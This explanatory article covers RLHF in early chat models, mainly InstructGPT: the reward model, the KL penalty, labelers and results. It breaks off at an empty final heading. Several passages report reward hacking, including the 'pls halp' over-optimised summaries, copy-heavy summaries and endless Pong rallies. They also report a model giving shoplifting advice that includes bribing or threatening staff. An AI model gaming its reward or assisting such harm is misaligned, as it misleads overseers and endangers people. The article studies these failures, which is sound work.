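# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in early chat models: what was published about it and how it shaped behaviour

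## How human feedback is turned into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019, and during 2022 several developers used it to build chat assistants. The best known was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

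RLHF starts from a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Repeatedly choosing a token, appending it and running the program again produces text. Developers first train the model solely to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of writing from the web, books and computer code. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and RLHF is now only one part of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts it alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Chat assistants did not use that newer kind in 2022, when post-training mostly meant RLHF.

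### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Lambert's example gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the right name, George W. Bush, and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a treaty on plant varieties, and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert compares this with the reply of Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, which gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and then stops.

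A base model sometimes continues a request instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a family of models called InstructGPT, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the completion OpenAI printed, the base model GPT-3 responded with four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the request were text on a random webpage. That continuation is reasonable because a page with one such request may well be a worksheet that lists many.

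In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the research paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that a base model often fails to follow a user's instructions because it was trained for a different objective, predicting the next token on a webpage. When they asked GPT-3 what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it wrote out four multiple-choice options without choosing one. They chose that prompt to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time. Users could also get better results by putting a few worked examples before the request. Much of the ability was therefore already in the base model, and OpenAI described the later training as a way to "unlock" it.

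### Step 1: supervised fine-tuning

The first step is imitation. The developer pays people, here called labelers, to write good answers to a collection of prompts, then trains the base model on those pairs. The training is the same next-token prediction as before, but the text now consists of requests followed by answers instead of general web text, so the model learns to follow a request with an answer.

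Training a model to imitate human-written examples achieves much of what a developer wants, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives some reasons to go further. Imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the example. It also pushes the model to copy every example, including the poor ones. And the model trains on text that people wrote but, when used, has to continue its own text, where small errors can lead it away from anything in the examples.

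Another, more basic limit is that someone has to be able to write the answer. Many people who could not write a good poem can tell which of two poems is better, and the next step relies on that ability.

### Step 2: a reward model trained on comparisons

In the second step, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the best one. Each judgement that one answer is better than another is called a comparison.

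Labelers can say which of two outputs is better more consistently than they can score each one out of ten, although scores would seem to carry more information. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried scores in an earlier version of the work reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They gave them up because two good labelers would use the scale differently, and the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing outputs.

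Labelers cannot read everything the model will write in training, so a reward model stands in for them. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had at most 60,000 human judgements for a task, while the model they were training produced 2 million samples. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token.

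The scores get their meaning from one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The reward model gives scores r_A and r_B to two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a labeler will prefer A is P = sigmoid(r_A − r_B). The function sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 for A gives 95%.

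Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

In training, the labelers' choices are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores, put through the formula, predict the choices as well as possible. For each comparison, training computes a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice, and changes the model's weights to reduce it. The loss is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. In the example above, it is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B.

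The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 5.2 and 4.2 give the same 73% as 1.2 and 0.2. A single score therefore means nothing until someone sets a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If half the labelers prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, the best a reward model can do is predict 50%, which doesn't distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from random disagreement.

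### Step 3: reinforcement learning against the reward model

The language model is now called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It takes a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats many thousands of times without a person reading the answers. Unlike in imitation training, the policy learns from its own answers, including bad ones.

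A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score produces whatever text scores highly, whether or not it makes sense. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, rewarding it for positive sentiment alone. Given a passage about a woman who would always love a man, it continued with the upbeat but incoherent "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The full objective is the reward minus beta times the log-probability ratio:

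R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy would write exactly y in response to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model it started from (normally the one from step 1). Log is the natural logarithm. β (beta) is a number the developer chooses to set how heavily the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model. R is the net reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the average of R over many prompts and answers as high as possible.

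If the policy and its starting model are equally likely to write an answer, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and nothing is deducted. The deduction grows as the policy becomes more likely than the starting model to write that answer. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

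Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, an answer with a reward model score of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 10 has a penalty of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which leaves a net reward of 1.0. An answer with a score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 30 has a penalty of 0.6, which leaves 0.9. The first answer gets the higher net reward despite its lower score because the policy had to move less far from the starting model to produce it.

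A log-ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as its starting model to write that exact answer, but over 100 tokens this is only about 10% more likely per token. The result also depends on β. Halving β to 0.01 gives the two answers net scores of 1.1 and 1.2, so training now pushes towards the second answer, even though the labelers and their comparisons are the same.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps some variety in the policy's outputs, which might otherwise converge on a single kind of answer, and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. There is reason to trust the reward model's scores only on that kind of text.

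A programming mistake by Ziegler and colleagues shows how the reward and the KL penalty work together. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was trained toward the lowest possible reward. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

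Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3 by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, training a new reward model on them and optimising the policy again.

### From backflips to summaries, 2017 to 2020

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, not language models. Labelers watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like the task. In the best-remembered result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. People can easily recognise a good backflip, even though it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. The researchers compared the clips for this experiment themselves, so the labelers were about as well informed as they could be.

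Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text using GPT-2, with labelers hired through Scale AI. Changing the style of a story took only about 5,000 comparisons. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 judgements, their models had become what they call "smart copiers": 98% of the sentences in summaries of news articles were copied whole from the source, as were 71% in summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers were instructed to mark down summaries that included information absent from the text, but the instructions did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of the Reddit summaries themselves, 26 were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model with supervised fine-tuning only. They also suspect that some labelers relied on copying because it is quick to check.

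The labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers called this result worrisome and concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than what the researchers meant by quality.

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, spent much of their effort on that problem. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept measuring agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team also started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their method follows the three steps in the order above. Their main result is that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained with human feedback, beat a model ten times its size that had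 only supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred the small model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the large model's 43%.

That gap is striking, but human feedback may not account for all of it. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and in a comparison at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models. The supervised models had also learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The researchers could not afford to test what the same labeler hours would have achieved if spent writing excellent examples, so the result does not show that comparisons are the better use of the money.

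### Over-optimisation

The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so training a policy too hard against it can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the rule that optimising hard for a measure makes it a worse measure.

 The usual pattern, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it, is a rise in true quality followed by a decline.

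Stiennon and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty so that some drifted much further than others, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, even though the reward model still predicted that labelers would like them. With the most optimisation, its scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

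A Reddit user wanted to take up gymnastics, and the human-written summary gave his age, his city and his wish to learn. The over-optimised policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by several lines of complaint and a plea for help. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge said that the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair, then added much the same complaint and plea. The policy had found a formula that the reward model scored highly and was applying it to everything. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" notes that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, which may be part of why they scored well. Presumably no labeler had ever judged a summary written this way, so the comparisons had not trained the reward model to give it a low score.

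Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the AI player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

A model that ends every summary with "pls halp" is obviously faulty and would not be released. Problems are harder to spot when the text reads well but is longer or more agreeable than it should be. Later studies, beginning with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured how quality rises and falls by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

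### Five questions about any RLHF model

Almost none of the choices described above are visible in the finished product. To understand why an RLHF model behaves as it does, someone outside the company would need to know five things.

1. Who were the labelers, and what did the developer tell them? The smart copiers came from one omission in a short set of instructions. OpenAI said of InstructGPT that its behaviour reflects the preferences of the labelers, of the researchers who instructed them and, indirectly, of its customers, with no guarantee that it matches those of any broader group.

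2. What comparisons did they make? This covers the number of comparisons, the prompts, which models wrote the answers, and whether more than one person judged each pair. A reward model knows only the kind of text that its labelers saw.

3. How did the developer build and test the reward model? Overall accuracy can hide a bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. For edits that made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. It had a taste for length, and a policy trained against it could exploit that.

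4. How did the developer optimise the policy? The algorithm matters, and so do the size of β, the length of training and whether the reward model got fresh comparisons along the way. The same reward model gave Stiennon and colleagues better summaries under light optimisation and "pls halp" under heavy optimisation.

5. Is the model on sale the model in the documents? A developer can publish a careful paper about one model and sell another. In a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI wrote that the models available to customers were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication. On the day the paper came out, then, it already described a different model from the one customers were using.

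## InstructGPT: the method, data and results OpenAI published

In their March 2022 paper and its appendices, Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers, prompts, reward model and training settings in enough detail to reconstruct most of what OpenAI did to train InstructGPT. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. All three use GPT-3's architecture, and the largest is the same size as GPT-3. "InstructGPT" here means these research models, not the versions OpenAI sold.

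### The labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It kept the team small so that researchers could train them, answer their questions in a shared chat room and revise confusing instructions.

The prompts would come from real users, and some would touch on sensitive subjects, so candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings (toxic, sexual, violent or political text, for example), and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
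- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and this question was its substitute.

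The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a grade of 6 for the writing, but used their judgement to make the final choice. Two of the four parts therefore selected people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers. This is reasonable quality control, but it also means the labelers' preferences were not independent of the researchers' own.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. These percentages describe the team only roughly, since 22% is four people and about half the team didn't respond.

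Nearly 90% of the respondents agreed that their pay was fair, but OpenAI did not publish the rate. In 2023 The News International reported that contractors who trained OpenAI's systems earned from $15 an hour, without benefits. The main contractor in that story, Alexej Savreux, shares his name with one of the labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues thank in their paper. The story is about work on ChatGPT, though, so the rate for InstructGPT may have been different.

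For each prompt, a labeler read several answers, gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts, contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The labeler then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings and used the scores and yes-or-no answers to evaluate the finished models.

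Labelers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same two suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not produce a team that agreed more often. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so the rankings rarely show whether the team would have agreed on a given choice or split evenly.

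### The prompts

OpenAI wanted prompts that reflected what its customers did, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions because it was bad at following them. So the labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were whatever tasks they could think of, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others were tasks based on uses that applicants had described when they joined the waitlist for OpenAI's service.

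OpenAI trained a first model on the labelers' answers to such prompts, using supervised fine-tuning alone, and offered it to customers in early 2021. It then collected customers' prompts to that model in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, after telling them that it might use their prompts for training. It did not use prompts from customers' live products, where consent was harder to get. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models only on prompts from customers who had none in the training data.

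The three steps of training used different prompts:

| Training step | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Only 11% of the nearly 13,000 training items were labelers' answers to prompts submitted by customers, although OpenAI's announcement described them all that way. The items were also less varied than the total suggests, because the researchers often turned a single instruction written by a labeler into several items by attaching different sets of worked examples to it. They did not publish the number of distinct instructions.

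The example answers were short, with a median length of 18 tokens (about a sentence) for prompts that labelers wrote and 39 tokens for prompts from customers.

Labelers also sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset by use. The largest group, at 45.6%, was what the paper calls generation, which included writing stories, advertisements and emails. The next largest groups were open questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarising (4.2%). Classification, questions about a supplied text and extracting details made up most of the rest. At least 96% of the data was in English.

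This mix differs a good deal from academic test collections, which favour tasks that a program can mark. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

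### The reward model

OpenAI used a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to train policies of all three sizes. It also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, which sometimes predicted the labelers' choices better, but the larger model was less stable to train and would have required far more compute during reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues say in the main text that the reward model started from the supervised model, but they explain in an appendix that the final version started from a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". They found that the starting point made little difference, though anyone reproducing the work from the main text alone would have built a slightly different reward model.

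Asking labelers to rank answers is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking K answers implicitly compares all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Labelers ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The paper doesn't give the total number of comparisons, but multiplying the 33,207 prompts by 6 and by 36 gives a range of about 200,000 to 1.2 million, minus the ties, which the researchers discarded.

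Those comparisons are not independent pieces of evidence, however. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together and trained on them one by one, the reward model overfitted: it memorised the answers it kept meeting and got worse at judging new ones. Their solution was to process all the comparisons from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

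loss = −[1 / (number of pairs)] × Σ log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the reward model's score for the answer the labeler preferred, r_l is its score for the other answer, and Σ sums over every pair of answers to that prompt. Training reduces the average of this loss over all prompts.

Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. All six pairs are in the right order, and the loss is 0.21. Swapping the scores of B and C puts one pair in the wrong order and raises the loss to 0.37. Because the loss is divided by the number of pairs, a prompt with 36 comparisons counts no more than a prompt with 6. The method is also faster, because the model processes each answer only once, however many comparisons it appears in.

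To test whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

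The drop of about three points is small, so the reward model did not depend much on individual labelers' quirks. But the left-out labelers had passed the same screening test and worked for the same researchers, so the experiment gives no reason to expect 69.6% accuracy in predicting the preferences of people outside that team.

### PPO-ptx and the "alignment tax"

The reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 rounds. In each round the policy answered one customer prompt and got one score, so it answered each of the roughly 31,000 prompts about eight times. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no KL penalty and to models trained with a penalty coefficient (β) of 2. The best values of β were between 0.01 and 0.02.

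Even so, the trained model was worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" because it came from training the model to follow instructions. They worried that if aligned models were less capable, customers would have an incentive to use unaligned ones.

Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going. During reinforcement learning they also gave the policy passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and rewarded it for predicting them well. They call this variant PPO-ptx, and its full objective adds one term to the one described earlier:

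average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y, and z is a passage of pretraining text. γ (gamma) sets how much predicting pretraining text counts. The researchers set it to 27.8, and setting it to zero gives plain PPO. They used eight pretraining passages for every answer, which doubled the training time.

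The appendix lists scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on several academic tests. The scores below are for prompts that include worked examples, and higher is better:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
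| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO lowered the model's SQuADv2 score by about a quarter and its translation score by about a third. PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss, and all of it on two of the four tests.

PPO-ptx compared less favorably with GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples, scoring 15.2 on DROP against GPT-3's 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, so most of the decline came from training the model to imitate the labelers' answers, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's claim in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities" is too strong given these scores.

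The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, instead of mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not restore the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures drift on answers to customers' prompts, which include few translation or reading-comprehension tasks. Pretraining text is much more varied, but it also contains material that developers would not want to reinforce. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing it in could make some bad behaviour more likely.

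Training InstructGPT took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI reported 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest PPO-ptx model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is about 86 billion billion operations. The InstructGPT figure does not include human labour.

### Results against GPT-3

Labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. They also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

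Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often continues a request instead of answering it. A fairer baseline is GPT-3 with a "few-shot" prompt, a fixed set of worked examples placed before every request. Labelers preferred the large InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time, and they preferred even the small InstructGPT to it more often than not. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prompts, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. GPT-3 might have done better if they had spent longer on the prompt, though perhaps not by enough to close the gap.

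The test prompts could also have made the comparison unfair, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The result hardly changed, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The unscreened labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

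The small model's win over the large one shows that labelers preferred an answer from a small model to a continuation from a large one, but not that the small model knew as much. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The researchers also measured specific faults.

On tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures don't cover claims the model makes from memory, where many users encounter invented facts.

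TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to the paper's summary of results, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the detailed section calls the gains in human ratings "small but significant". The test's automatic scoring may explain the difference, since the acknowledgements thank two of its creators for pointing out that this scoring overstated the improvement.

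**Toxicity.** The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, to complete. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it had no advantage. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, scoring 0.40 against 0.29 on an automatic measure of toxicity at 175 billion parameters. The training had made the model better at following instructions, whether they called for polite or offensive language.

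InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly the model divides its probability between them. An even split scores 1 bit of entropy and a certain choice scores 0. On one set of pairs, CrowS-Pairs, the large InstructGPT and GPT-3 both scored 0.41. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.24, which counts as more biased. But the measure counts any confident choice as bias, whether or not it fits a stereotype, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their models had simply become more certain of their answers.

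OpenAI noticed that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, although nearly all the training data was English prose. This benefit was unplanned, and OpenAI did not measure how often it occurred. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, the model wrote one in French, but when asked in Swedish, it wrote one almost entirely in English.

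### What reinforcement learning added

The comparisons with GPT-3 combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with the model that had only supervised fine-tuning shows what RLHF added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time.

It did not improve everything. OpenAI included these averages in its announcement:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised only | InstructGPT |
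|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the fall in toxicity and most of the gain in suitability. It did not improve TruthfulQA scores, which rose only after reinforcement learning.

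Most surprisingly, the rate of invented facts fell from 41.4% to 7.8% with supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 17.2% after reinforcement learning. The 17.2% figure comes from the announcement; the paper gives 21%, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. The headline claim that InstructGPT invents facts half as often as GPT-3 is correct, but the model trained without reinforcement learning invented them even less often.

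One possible explanation, which OpenAI did not test, is length. The supervised model had learned from answers that were often a single sentence, and short answers give a model fewer chances to make things up. The paper's samples fit this explanation. A labeler's example sentence for the word "serendipity" was 14 words long, while InstructGPT defined the word and then told a short story about a woman who moves to a new city. If labelers preferred the fuller answers, the reward model would have learned to score them higher, along with some of the made-up details in them.

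Later work makes it less likely that the result was an accident. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often leads models to state more false facts, and that both steps contribute.

The two models also differ in their supervised training. The supervised model in these tables was trained on 16 passes through the labelers' examples. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained on only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the difference between "supervised only" and "InstructGPT" may therefore come from this earlier step. The large effects would probably be in the same direction without this mismatch, but a gap of two points, like the one for suitability, might not.

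### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

Ouyang and colleagues told the labelers producing the training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed that order, a change that OpenAI's announcement does not mention. They explain that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", but that putting them first in training would have required difficult decisions that they left for later.

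The instructions printed in the paper are for the final evaluation. Under them, labelers should usually prefer a more truthful and harmless answer to a more helpful one. The exception is an answer that is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan. In borderline cases, labelers should ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. For the training data, labelers were instead told to put helpfulness first.

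The effect of prioritising helpfulness in training is clearest in one sample, a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responds with more questions of the same type, including how to get away with murder, and gives no advice. InstructGPT's answer starts with a caveat that no method is guaranteed, then gives a paragraph of practical advice that includes disguising the goods and bribing or threatening an employee. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, and they attribute the answer to their decision to put helpfulness first.

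"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" calls this obedience "perhaps the greatest limitation" of the models. OpenAI's researchers had considered training the model to refuse, but they hesitated because the harm in a request depends on its context (someone might want toxic text to train a filter against it) and because a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. The early InstructGPT models helped with shoplifting because of how OpenAI decided to handle instructions, and the same method could have produced a different model if it had decided otherwise.

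The stricter evaluation mostly failed to catch the problem. Labelers marked answers for sexual or violent content, for denigrating protected groups and for encouraging abuse, but such answers were too rare among ordinary customers' prompts to show a reliable difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts had sensitive content. The 85% preference rate is good evidence of how InstructGPT handles everyday requests, but very little evidence of what it will do for someone with bad intentions.

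InstructGPT's hedging also seems to come from the instructions given to labelers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome, listed the ball's size and density among the unknowns, and only at the end said that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. If so, labelers favoured cautious answers, the reward model learned that preference, and the policy then hedged even on questions that have a plain answer.

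Training prioritized helpfulness, but labelers evidently still rewarded caution. An answer that covers every possibility can look both thorough and modest, so a labeler could prefer it for either reason. The final instructions include a warning against long and rambling answers, but it is unclear from the paper whether the training instructions did too. The researchers did not test the explanation by changing the wording and comparing the resulting models, so it remains a plausible suspicion.

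InstructGPT could also accept a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts" believe it helps the brain leave its altered state. The researchers thought this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. Under the final instructions for labelers, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should correct the premise, not reply that the matter is unclear. But this rule could shape the model's behaviour only if labelers had applied it to enough examples during training.

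### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues write that their model reflects what a particular set of labelers preferred while doing a paid job, under instructions from the people paying them. They avoid the broader claim, which researchers often make, that RLHF aligns a model with "human preferences" or "human values".

The researchers also count themselves and OpenAI's customers among the influences on the model. The customers determined which requests the model was trained on, and their interests can conflict with those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with names supplied by its own employees, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Labelers saw a prompt without knowing who had sent it or why, so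 they had to guess what the person wanted.

The InstructGPT researchers set out to show that the method can align a model with the preferences of one specific group for one specific use. They do not claim that the labelers, the customers or the researchers themselves were the right group. They doubt that anyone could train a single system that suits everybody. One option they suggest is to build models that can represent the preferences of different groups, though someone would still have to choose the groups, and the models would also affect people outside those groups.

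"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" argues against simply averaging labelers' preferences when a text mainly affects a minority, whose views should perhaps count for more. The InstructGPT data could not support such a weighting because most comparisons had only one labeler. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a different labeler would have reversed about one choice in four.

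The tests with new labelers show that OpenAI had not merely fitted the model to the original 40, and they are the best evidence of its wider appeal. But the new labelers came from the same two suppliers and did the same sort of paid work, so their agreement doesn't show what the wider public would prefer, or what people would prefer in the cases where they disagree most.

### What OpenAI kept private

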